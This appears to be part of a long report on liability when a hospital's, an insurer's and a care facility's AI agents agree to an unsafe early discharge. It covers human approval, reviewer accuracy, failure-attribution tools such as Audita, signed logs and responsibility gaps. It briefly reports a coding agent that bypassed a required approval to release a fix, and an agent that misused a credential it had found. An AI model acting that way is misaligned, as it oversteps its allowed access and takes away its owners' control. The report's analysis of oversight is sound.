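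IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and lets users add their own limits. Its examples of high-stakes actions include final decisions in health care and actions that may trigger liability. Discharging a patient early would qualify on both grounds, so an owner that followed this advice would not have let the agreement take effect without human approval. The framework is guidance for organisations and creates no right to compensation, but a court could use it as evidence of what a careful owner does.

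The framework includes an example from Dayos, a company that sells automation software and uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

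Owners can't always rely on an agent to wait for approval. IMDA's working group on liability heard about a coding agent that needed permission from a company's head of engineering to release a fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the restriction and released the fix. IMDA therefore recommends enforcing approval through the surrounding system rather than instructions to the agent, and blocking the action if nobody is available to approve it. A hospital would then keep the patient in bed until someone answers.

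Reviewing decisions afterwards works when an owner can undo them. IMDA's group gave the example of a company that reviews its agent's purchases once a week and has a contractual right to cancel them. A weekly review of discharges would have come too late to help the patient who fell.

### Where should approval sit?

A common argument for human approval is that a second reader catches what the first one missed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which examines errors by clinicians and language models, points out that this works only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. It also criticises guidance on clinical AI for calling for human oversight without explaining where to place it or how to tell whether it works.

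The same point applies to three human reviewers. If each misses 20% of unsafe deals and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of unsafe deals will get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if none of them can see the combination that makes a deal unsafe, adding reviewers will not help.

This could easily happen in the discharge case if each owner's screen showed only that owner's part of the deal. The hospital's nurse would see an early discharge with remote monitoring and assume the facility had staff at night. The insurer's reviewer would see a refusal to fund a nurse and assume the hospital would keep the patient until the patient no longer needed one. The facility's reviewer would see an admission without a night nurse and assume the hospital had judged the patient fit for it. All three could reasonably approve, and the patient would still fall.

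A single reviewer who sees all the final terms could notice the problem. This person would need to know the discharge date, the night cover and the patient's condition, but not the insurer's budget or the other limits that the owners keep secret. The reviewer would also need authority to stop the deal for all three owners, which the owners could grant by contract. The hospital's discharge nurse is an obvious candidate, although that nurse could feel pressure to approve because the hospital needs free beds.

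If the agents make 400 agreements a day and each takes two minutes to read, one person would need 13 hours and 20 minutes to review them all. Two minutes may be too short to check a patient's record and call the facility. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take almost 67 hours a day, enough to occupy more than eight people on eight-hour shifts.

The owners could instead ask for approval only when an agreement falls outside agreed bounds. Suppose 20 of the 400 agreements do, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each.

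| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Review time per day | Likely result in the discharge case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner approves separately | That owner's own terms | 13 h 20 min per owner, 40 h in total | All three could approve |
| One reviewer approves every deal | All final terms | 13 h 20 min | A careful reviewer would stop it |
| One reviewer approves exceptions | All final terms of flagged deals | 3 h 20 min | A careful reviewer would stop it if the bounds flagged it |

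The third arrangement depends on how the owners set the bounds. A system that checked only each owner's limits would have flagged nothing in the discharge case. The owners would therefore need a shared rule, such as sending the reviewer every discharge before day 7 that lacks confirmed night cover.

Such a rule catches only combinations that someone has thought of. The owners could also have the reviewer read a random sample of the other 380 agreements, much as Dayos audits its automated IT requests. For a hospital, this seems the best of these arrangements, because it gives the reviewer enough time for the dangerous cases and some chance of finding new ones.

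### How often do reviewers catch errors?

Researchers have mostly tested clinicians who check an AI system's diagnosis or draft, rather than people who approve a bargain between agents. The results vary widely.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a discouraging study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

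No hospital would knowingly use a tool that was wrong so often. But the first ten suggestions built trust in the tool, much as a nurse might come to trust one after approving hundreds of safe discharges, before an unsafe one appears.

Newer evidence is more encouraging. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors in Spain conduct 260 consultations with simulated patients. A computer randomly determined whether the doctor saw suggestions from an AI assistant. The doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and the list included a correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it.

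When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. That difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Doctors often made the same mistake unaided, so the shared mistakes can't all be attributed to the assistant. The researchers chose difficult cases, and one researcher works for the company that makes the assistant.

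A randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) also found that AI assistance helped pathologists diagnose cases. In the trial's first period, their odds of being correct were about 2.5 times as high with it as without it. They became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in only 32 observations (0.6%), and in 12 of those they abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

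These results conflict less than they seem to. The pathology trial counted harm as a share of all observations, and this kind of harm is rare if the AI is usually right. The mammogram study measured what happened when the AI was wrong. A hospital with a reliable agent could likewise have very few bad discharges even if a nurse misses most of the agent's mistakes.

Reviewers can catch errors that are visible. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

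According to the same review, omissions are harder to find because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. The danger in the discharge case was such an omission. An agreement that lists a date, a bed and remote monitoring can look complete, and a tired reviewer may not ask about night care. A line reading "Night nurse: none" would make the omission visible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If a hospital lets nurses approve with one click but requires a written explanation for each rejection, it therefore encourages them to approve. IMDA suggests that for high-risk actions, reviewers could be required to write a justification whether they approve or reject.

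It also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long reviews take. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Planting a few unsafe deals among the real ones, with safeguards to stop the planted deals from taking effect, would show which is true.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and a person who absorbs the blame similarly protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

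A nurse who approves 400 agreements a day could easily end up in this position. The hospital would have chosen the agent, written its mandate and allowed two minutes for each review. But if a patient fell, the clearest fact in the file would be the nurse's approval.

*The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an interview study by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee that shows how work can come to look like this. They interviewed 16 US workers, six in health care, five in finance and five in management, who had all used AI decision support regularly for at least three months.

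In some jobs, the AI advised a professional who still made the decision. In others, it acted as a manager that set default schedules or allocations, and workers had to justify departing from them. In a third role, which the researchers called the "arbiter", the AI made the decision, for example to refuse a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. One finance worker said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer."

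These workers had to answer for decisions they could neither change nor fully explain. They wanted reasons they could pass on, and a way to report circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. Sixteen interviews can't show how common the problem is, and the researchers did not speak to the managers who had bought the systems. Still, a nurse who had to defend a deal between three agents would probably have a harder time than these workers did, because two of the agents would belong to other organisations.

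California's rule that refusals must name a responsible professional gives the patient's doctor someone to call who has the power to reconsider. But if the insurer gives that professional only seconds per case and discourages disagreement with the software, the rule mainly identifies a person to blame. An owner can reduce this risk by giving reviewers enough time, the full terms and real power to refuse.

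### What does approval change in law?

Approval makes it harder for an owner to escape the contract. If an authorised nurse reads the terms and accepts them, the hospital can no longer argue that its agent exceeded its mandate or that nobody could have expected the outcome. Approval also gives a court a person whose knowledge it can examine. Without such a person, it is difficult to apply *Quoine*, the Singapore case about trading software, to language models.

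In a negligence claim, approval can help or hurt the owner. If a nurse read the record, called the facility and was falsely assured about night cover, that would be good evidence that the hospital took care. If the nurse approved the deal in four seconds while the screen displayed "Night nurse: none", that would suggest carelessness. The fault might lie with the nurse, or with the hospital for demanding 400 approvals a day. Either way, the patient would normally sue the hospital, which is vicariously liable for the nurse's negligence. The nurse could still face disciplinary action.

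Madeira and colleagues, writing about psychiatry in Europe, warn that clinicians can remain formally responsible while deferring to the software in practice. They want clinicians to test an AI's output against the patient's circumstances and record why they followed or rejected it. This would make approval more meaningful, but it would be hard to do in two minutes.

A token approval may also leave data protection duties in place. An owner might add a reviewer to avoid the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions, but a court following the reasoning in *SCHUFA* could still treat a discharge as automated if the nurse approved whatever the agents agreed.

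In the US, adding a human reviewer could take the hospital's agent outside FDA review, which would make the patient more dependent on that reviewer's attention.

The hospital's approval does not by itself release the insurer or the facility. The insurer might argue that the nurse's decision broke the chain of causation, because the nurse could have stopped the transfer. This argument would be strongest if the nurse knew that nobody would be there at night and approved the transfer anyway. It would be weaker if the nurse had overlooked the problem, since the other owners could expect a busy reviewer to make that kind of mistake. The insurer's refusal to pay and the facility's decision to admit the patient would still be causes of the fall under the but-for test.

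The nurse's carelessness could change how the owners divide the loss. A court might raise the hospital's share from 50% to 60%, for example, or from €150,000 to €180,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient could still claim just as much from the others.

Approval could also make the other owners' position worse. If reviewers at all three organisations had read both terms, knew that the patient would be unsafe and approved the deal anyway, the owners could no longer say that nobody knew about the combination. The patient could then argue more easily that the owners had acted in concert.

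## Can records show what each agent contributed?

The discharge case includes the facts of the negotiation. A real patient would first have to find out which agent offered what, and the three organisations the patient might sue would hold the evidence.

### What each owner's log leaves out

Each owner's log covers only its own side of the negotiation, and the owner can edit it. Suppose the hospital's log includes a message from the facility's agent confirming night cover, and the facility's log doesn't. At least one log is wrong, but nobody can tell which from two ordinary log files. An owner whose log looks damaging also has a reason to withhold it until a court orders disclosure, and by then the minimum retention period under the EU AI Act may have passed.

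In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing information hinders tracing a failure to its source. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems, along with all the inputs each component had received. The best method that worked from the records alone identified the responsible component in 66% of cases and the decisive step in 30%. Without the inputs and the details of how the system was set up, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Owners whose agents bargain with each other are in much the same position, because neither side can see the inputs or setup of the other's agent.

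### How well can software find the agent at fault?

Researchers call this task "failure attribution". The standard test, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) and contains 184 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. For each run, software must name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. At first, the best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, as Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita*.

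Scores have risen since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to map which agent's work influenced which in each log, and then to search the map for the error. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) worked backwards from the final result through the handovers between agents.

| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
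|---|---|---|---|
| Best early methods | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, short runs (about 9 steps) | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, long runs (about 52 steps) | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, all runs, with the task's correct answer supplied | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA (about 156 steps), with a smaller model | 52.3% | 23.6% |

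Some much higher scores are misleading. The method in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 91.4% of cases on Who&When Pro, a larger test whose makers inserted errors into agents' runs. The method had been trained on other runs from the same test, and it scored only 45.4% and 33.3% on the two parts of the original Who&When. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), the inserted errors can be recognized by their wording. A classifier that read each step in isolation found the fault in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the agent systems.

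*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes another shortcut. In the paper's data, always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most failures the agent had given up early, and replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596.

Identifying the agent at fault is also easier than finding where it went wrong. In one test from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a language model picked the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. An expert witness who correctly blamed the insurer but pointed to the wrong message would not help a court much.

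Which agent is blamed can also depend on a convention. Suppose the insurer's agent refused to fund a nurse at 10:00, and at 11:00 the hospital's agent, whose job included checking the whole plan, accepted the refusal. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step is the refusal. Chen and colleagues would choose the acceptance, because they assign a mistake to a later checker who was supposed to catch it and didn't. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises tests that allow only one label and offers a test that accepts several perspectives.

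These tests also involve teams that fail at a shared task, whereas in the discharge case each agent succeeded at the task its owner had given it.

### How Audita builds and reads a record

Du and Chen developed Audita at Duke University for this kind of dispute between organisations. They designed it for factories where robots and AI agents from several companies work together, but its method could apply to a negotiation.

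In Du and Chen's scheme, each message includes its author's name, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, the effect its author is committing to, and a digital signature. When the hospital's agent gave up day 7, its message would have to cite the offers that prompted the concession. Du and Chen treat such a citation as an admission by the author, so nobody has to guess afterwards which offer influenced which.

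At regular intervals, the system computes a short fingerprint of all the messages in that period and links it to the previous fingerprint. Changing an old message would change that period's fingerprint and expose the edit. If several organisations are involved, each can sign every fingerprint, so that none can rewrite the history alone. Recipients also sign for what they receive. In the dispute about night cover, the parties could check whether the sealed record contains a confirmation signed by the facility.

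After an accident, an investigator defines the outcome, such as a fall at night with no nurse present. Audita traces the citations back from that outcome and discards every command that had no effect on it. If the insurer's agent had also proposed ending the remote monitoring and nobody had agreed, Audita would discard that proposal, however careless it was.

Audita then grades the remaining acts by asking what would have happened without them. It counts failures to act only if someone had registered a duty to act beforehand. Finally, it replays the events with the suspected cause changed and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a margin set in advance.

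### Grading the discharge case

The grade of a cause is

1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here X is a smallest set of acts such that changing all of them would have prevented the outcome. W is a set of other facts that the investigator must hold fixed at their actual values for those changes to prevent it, and the bars mean "the number of items in". Each owner receives the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its acts.

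In the basic version of the discharge case, changing any one owner's act would have changed the outcome, so each act passes the but-for test. Each act is therefore a cause with |X| = 1 and |W| = 0, and all three owners score 1.

In the variant, where the facility had no nurse available, the hospital still scores 1. The insurer's refusal and the facility's shortage would both have to change, so together they form one cause with |X| = 2, and the insurer and the facility each score 1/2.

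W matters when agents react to each other. Suppose that in the basic version, if the insurer had agreed to pay, the hospital's agent would have moved the discharge to day 3, when the patient would have fallen even with a nurse there. Changing the refusal alone would then not prevent the fall, but changing it while holding the date at day 5 would, so |X| = 1, |W| = 1 and the insurer's grade drops to 1/2. Such reactions are normal in bargaining, but Du and Chen's accident scenarios contain none, so W is always empty there and an act receives a grade above zero exactly when it passes the NESS test.

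The result for the variant also depends on which acts the investigator includes. The grades of 1/2 cover the refusal and the shortage. But all three agents also had to accept the final agreement, and the patient would have stayed in hospital if any had declined. Because Audita uses each owner's highest grade, counting those acceptances would raise all three owners to 1 again.

### Why a grade is not a share of the damages

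The grades add up to 3 in the basic version and 2 in the variant, so multiplying each one by the €300,000 loss would give a total of €900,000 or €600,000. Du and Chen state that the grades need not sum to one and do not apportion legal liability.

Scaling the grades down so that they total 100% would not solve the problem. If a third failure would also have been enough to leave the night uncovered, the insurer's grade would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the insurer was just as careless. Courts also base each party's share largely on fault, which these grades do not measure.

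Another method, the Shapley value from game theory, does produce shares that add up to the whole. It introduces the acts one at a time in every possible order and counts how often each act completes the harm. In the variant, the early discharge completes the harm in four of the six possible orders, and the refusal and the shortage in one each.

| Measure | Hospital | Insurer | Facility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
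| Audita's grade, basic version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Audita's grade, variant | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley value, basic version | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value, variant | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the steps of an agent's run. In a constructed test where two steps jointly caused a failure, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and assigned about zero to an uninvolved third step. In the variant, it would assign €200,000 to the hospital and €50,000 to each of the others. This division measures only causal influence, so it would stay the same if the insurer had refused the nurse out of malice.

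### Separating breach from causation

Audita assesses fault separately. Participants register their duties in advance, and the system checks each participant's signed messages against those duties and the information that participant had received. It finds a participant culpable only if the participant breached a duty and its conduct has a causal grade above zero.

Asking separately whether a party breached a duty and whether it contributed to harm allows for verdicts that labeling one party the culprit can't express. If the facility skipped a required safety check for a patient whose transfer was later cancelled, it breached a duty but caused no harm. The hospital, in another case, might follow every registered duty and still contribute to a fall by discharging the patient.

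Audita's finding of culpability therefore depends on which duties the owners registered. If the three owners had registered only a duty to stay within their agents' limits, Audita would report that all three caused the fall but none was culpable. On the same facts, it would report all three as culpable if they had registered a duty to accept no discharge before day 7 without confirmed night cover. When Du and Chen changed only the registered standard in their own incidents, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of them. A court therefore can't determine from even a perfect record what the owners should have promised to check.

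Du and Chen also prove that no test based only on such a record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused harm. Some harm comes from honest mistakes by participants who followed every rule.

### What the experiments found

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers worked in parallel, another agent combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. They deliberately inserted some errors. They scored each method by the total distance between its grades and the correct ones, so lower is better. A language model acting as judge scored 0.589, Shapley values scored 0.223 and Audita scored 0.159, even though Audita did not see the correct answers to the problems.

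In 138 of 145 failures, the solver that made the mistake and the agent that combined the answers were joint causes. A method that identifies only one cause would have missed at least one of them in each of those 138 failures.

The second test, CulpaBench, simulates accidents in a factory with several robots, using patterns drawn mainly from 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita's error was zero in all five main types of accident, while the best language-model judges had an average error of 0.303. In 300 accidents that nobody had caused, Audita assigned no blame, but the judges always named someone, even when the instructions offered "none" as an answer.

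The perfect score confirms that Audita does its calculation correctly, because Du and Chen wrote separate software to compute the correct answers. But they defined those answers with the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, so the score doesn't show whether a judge would accept the calculation. None of the 42 accident records included two failures that were each sufficient to cause the accident, which is the pattern in the variant. Du and Chen took that pattern from legal and philosophical writing.

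The tests of tampering are more convincing. Forged messages had no effect on the signed record, but in an unsigned copy they framed an innocent participant in all 450 attempts. When messages were deleted, Audita reported a range of possible grades and identified who had written the missing messages. In 600 further incidents, dishonest insiders with valid keys manipulated events so that a participant who had followed every rule became a real cause of the harm. Audita gave the victim a causal grade of 1 each time but never found it culpable.

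Audita loses its advantage without replay. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly less often than any of the three language-model judges using the same underlying model.

### Rented models, phone calls and borrowed keys

Du and Chen's guarantees depend on three assumptions, and the owners in the discharge case would struggle to meet any of them.

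Exact replay requires the same model, the same random seeds and a server with no other traffic, which would slightly change how the computer rounds numbers. An owner that rents its model from a cloud provider shares servers with other customers, and the provider may withdraw that model version before a trial. Audita then has to repeat the negotiation many times and compare the results statistically.

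Audita's statistical test is strict. With 200 replays each of the original and altered negotiations and a 5% limit on false reports, the measured risk must fall by about 21 percentage points more than the chosen margin. If the margin is 10 points, the risk must fall by about 31. Suppose paying for a nurse cuts unsafe deals from 90% of replays to 65%. Audita would not report the refusal to pay as a cause, although a 25-point drop is very unlikely to be chance.

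All three owners would also have to make their agents available. Even researchers with full control of their systems rarely run this kind of test. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a review of 41 papers on agent failures, in which two language models classified the methods. One model identified one paper that restored an agent to an earlier state and let it continue, and the other identified three.

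A successful replay would show only how the deal might have changed. Du and Chen could rerun their simulated factory to see whether a robot still hit someone, but nobody can rerun a patient's night in the hospital, so doctors would still have to testify about whether a nurse would have prevented the fall. A change that prevents harm also may not identify the original cause, as *ReplayRCA* (2026) acknowledges about its own scoring. For example, waiting until day 7 would have kept the patient safe in both versions, regardless of who was most to blame.

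Audita also assumes that participants influence each other only through recorded messages. A hospital manager who phones the insurer to ask for a quick discharge would leave no trace in the record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not shift it onto others. Missing mandates are an even larger gap. If the record begins with the agents' first offers, it leaves out the limits that people set for them, so each owner would need to sign and seal its mandate as well.

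The last assumption is that nobody steals a signing key. If someone does, a signature still shows whose key signed a message, but not who used the key. An agent could misuse a carelessly stored signing key, as the PocketOS agent misused a credential it had found. If an owner leaves its key with the company that hosts its agent, how far others can trust its signature also depends on that company's security.

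### Who would make the owners keep such a record?

An owner that expects its record to be embarrassing has little reason to adopt such a system voluntarily. Srinivasan therefore proposes that regulators require a log at every handover between agents, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. The logs would need little storage, since a signed message in Audita takes up 393 bytes.

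Yao would add a similar requirement to tort law. Developers would have to meet a "Reasonable Agent" standard that includes keeping logs fit for use as evidence, so a developer whose agent left no usable logs could be at fault for that alone.

Srinivasan also wants each agent to carry a verifiable identity that links it to its developer, because a complete log has limited use if nobody can tell whose agent acted. In a negotiation, the identity would need to name the owner too. Three hospitals might use the same company's agent with different mandates, and the developer's name would not show which hospital had agreed to day 5.

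The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and made agent identity and authentication a core research priority. Its concept paper considers how to adapt existing identity-management standards to systems with several agents. Srinivasan notes that no law yet requires anyone to use the resulting tools.

Existing logging formats also provide too little evidence for resolving a dispute between owners. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published common conventions for recording what agents do. Du and Chen object that these don't tie an entry to a signature or prove that the log is complete. A draft internet standard for agents' audit trails adds chained fingerprints and optional signatures, but each trail has a single author and includes no receipts from the other side.

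### Trade secrets and patient data

A full record would expose information that owners have good reason to keep from each other. The insurer's mandate might show the most it would pay for a night nurse, and a facility that saw this figure could demand it in every later transfer. Replay would require disclosing even more, including the agent's instructions and the exact version of its model. But if the owners share only their messages, they leave out the kind of information that Chen and colleagues' tests found accuracy fell sharply without.

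Audita offers a partial solution because the shared record needs only fingerprints. The insurer could keep its mandate encrypted. After the fall, it could reveal the mandate to an independent expert appointed by the court, who would check it against the fingerprint, so the insurer couldn't substitute a more generous mandate. But if the insurer refused to reveal it, the fingerprint would prove only that a mandate had existed, and the court would have to order disclosure.

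The messages would also contain health data, which the owners shouldn't keep forever. A record that nobody can alter seems to conflict with that duty. Du and Chen propose encrypting the personal data and later destroying the key, which makes the data unreadable but leaves the fingerprints intact.

A hospital that destroyed the key after six months could say it was protecting the patient's privacy, but it would also be destroying messages the patient needed as evidence to sue it. An independent custodian could instead hold the key until the time limit for claims had passed, and release the data earlier if the patient asked.

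## Can responsibility always be shared out in full?

Even with a complete record, each of the three owners in the discharge case might admit only a small fault, and the patient could feel that three small faults are too little to account for a serious injury. Philosophers have long argued about whether some responsibility can be left over that no one bears. A paper from April 2026 sets out to prove that this must happen once AI agents are autonomous enough.

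### Many hands and learning machines

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the results. He called this the "problem of many hands". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues draw on that work when they warn that responsibility for AI agents may become too diffuse to have any force.

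Inside an organisation, a chain of command eases the problem. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that systems of several agents lack one, and the three owners in the discharge case have no common superior either.

Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in 2004, when he coined the term "responsibility gap". As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, people hold manufacturers responsible for machines because manufacturers control them. But nobody fully controls a machine that learns, so society must either ban it or accept that no one is responsible for some of what it does.

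In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) retells one of Matthias's examples, a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in biopsy images. Its developers made the system very unlikely to miss a cancer but took less care to prevent false alarms, which can cause healthy people expense and distress. The developers chose to accept more false alarms, so this is a less clear example of a responsibility gap than it seems.

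Da Silva also reports a stricter definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap exists only if something with minimal agency performs an act, no one is responsible for it, and a person who did the same thing would have been responsible. The hospital's agent meets the first condition. It also meets the last, because a human negotiator who gave up day 7 without asking about night cover would be to blame. But the hospital gave its agent permission to accept day 5 and let the deal take effect unread, so it is hard to say that no one was responsible.

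### Can a group decide and leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that some responsibility can be left unassigned, even when every member of a group is human and well informed. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) gives a version of his example. Three academics must decide whether to interview a candidate, who needs a majority on each of three criteria. One academic thinks she is a poor researcher, another that she is a poor teacher, and the third that she would neglect administration. All three would therefore reject her, but she wins every criterion by two votes to one and gets the interview. If the interview was a mistake, each academic can point to an honest vote against her.

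Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees reply that each academic could have voted against her on everything. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they call it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases. On their account, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it under the NESS test and had a reasonable option less likely to contribute to it.

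Duijf and Van De Putte agree that this removes the gap from Pettit's example, provided that insincere voting is acceptable. They prove that the same is true of any voting rule under which meeting another criterion never counts against a candidate. Some rules without this property can still leave nobody responsible.

Gaps in responsibility are easier to find outside committees. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) imagine two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they pick different ones. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a better option. The hospital was better placed than the friends, because waiting until day 7 would have kept the patient safe whatever the other owners did.

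Braham and van Hees also prove that, unless one person can dictate the result, a procedure that always leaves someone responsible must sometimes make people responsible for different features of the outcome. They call this fragmentation. For example, the hospital might be responsible mainly for the early date and the insurer for the missing nurse. Comparing their blame would then require judging which feature mattered more, and each owner would have a reason to dispute that judgment.

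Naumov and Tao (2025) use a simpler test in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. Under this test, people are responsible for an outcome if at some point they could have prevented it, whatever anyone else did. In their example, the president must order the launch of US nuclear missiles, and two officers must then turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. After a launch, all three are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. If the president gives the order but the missiles aren't launched, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because no single person could have guaranteed a launch.

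A negotiation that needs everyone's consent works the same way. Each of the three owners could have refused the deal, so all three are responsible for the early discharge. The gap would have appeared if the talks had failed and the patient had caught an infection while waiting in hospital, because no owner could have secured an agreement alone.

Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see all earlier moves, a procedure has no gaps only if, however events unfold, one person at some point has the power to settle the matter either way. A nurse who can only veto deals lacks that power. The nurse would also need authority to order a safe transfer, including a night nurse paid for by the insurer, and an insurer is unlikely to grant that.

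*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) considers the opposite fault, in which several people share responsibility for one outcome. It proves that any procedure that always avoids this must select a single person to decide. Independent owners therefore can't rule out both faults and still bargain as equals.

### Holding the organisation responsible

Another way to close a gap is to blame the group itself. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts found no individual whose legal responsibility matched the scale of the disaster.

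List argues that a company can be responsible in its own right if it can make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, has access to the relevant information, and controls what it does. A well-organised company can meet these conditions through its procedures, even if no single employee is seriously at fault. A crowd whose movements accidentally cause a stampede can't, because it has no shared way of forming aims or making decisions.

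This helps with gaps in responsibility within each owner. Nobody at the hospital read the agreement, but the hospital as an organisation decided that nobody had to. It does little for gaps between owners, because the hospital, the insurer and the facility have no common goals and no joint body that could consider whether a transfer is safe. Together they are therefore more like List's crowd than his company. They would be closer to being a group agent if they set up a permanent board to run the exchange and review its results.

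List also warns against assuming that a responsible group must exist whenever a gap would be unwelcome. Some harms are nobody's fault. If the patient had fallen despite careful planning and a nurse at the bedside, the injury would not have left a gap in responsibility.

### Are gaps rare or harmless?

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps need much attention. According to Da Silva, Daniel Tigard argues that other practices, such as explaining the decision, can deal with many apparent gaps in blame. Peter Königs has questioned whether the gaps are a real problem. Strict liability offers some support for these doubts, because it can compensate a victim even when no one deserves blame.

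An explanation doesn't pay for an injured person's operation, and Da Silva points out that better explanations can fail to narrow a gap in culpability. Compensation isn't always enough either, because the injured person may also want an apology from someone who accepts that they did wrong.

Gaps in responsibility should be rarest where known organisations own the agents. Leibo and colleagues worry most about agents without owners, such as one that earns enough to rent its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Each agent in the discharge case has an owner that chose to use it and set its limits. It is therefore unlikely that nobody is responsible, but this doesn't settle whether the owners' shares must add up to full responsibility.

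### A theorem about leftover responsibility

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether any rule that meets four conditions can divide responsibility for every type of outcome among people and AI agents that influence one another. In the paper's notation, ρᵢ is the share that the rule gives to person or agent i.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
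|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only members who affected the outcome get a share | ρᵢ > 0 only if CEᵢ > 0 |
| Foreseeability bound | No share is larger than the member's foresight | ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ |
| Non-vacuity | At least one share is substantial | ρᵢ ≥ τ for some i |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | Σρᵢ = 1 |

CEᵢ measures how much the member's action changed the probability of the outcome. Foresight, κᵢ, is the probability of the outcome given what the member did and knew at the time. The minimum τ is a number above zero that the rule's designers choose in advance.

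The theorem concerns loops that contain both people and AI agents. In one of its examples, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose response goes back to the diagnostic model. The number of members in the smallest such loop is |C|, which is 3 here.

Tibebu and Shemtaga score an agent from 0 to 1 on how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and from 0 to 1 on how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two scores to measure the agent's autonomy. An agent that always acts outside what its supervisor would approve and scores 0.8 for independent beliefs has an autonomy of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Let a be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in the loop.

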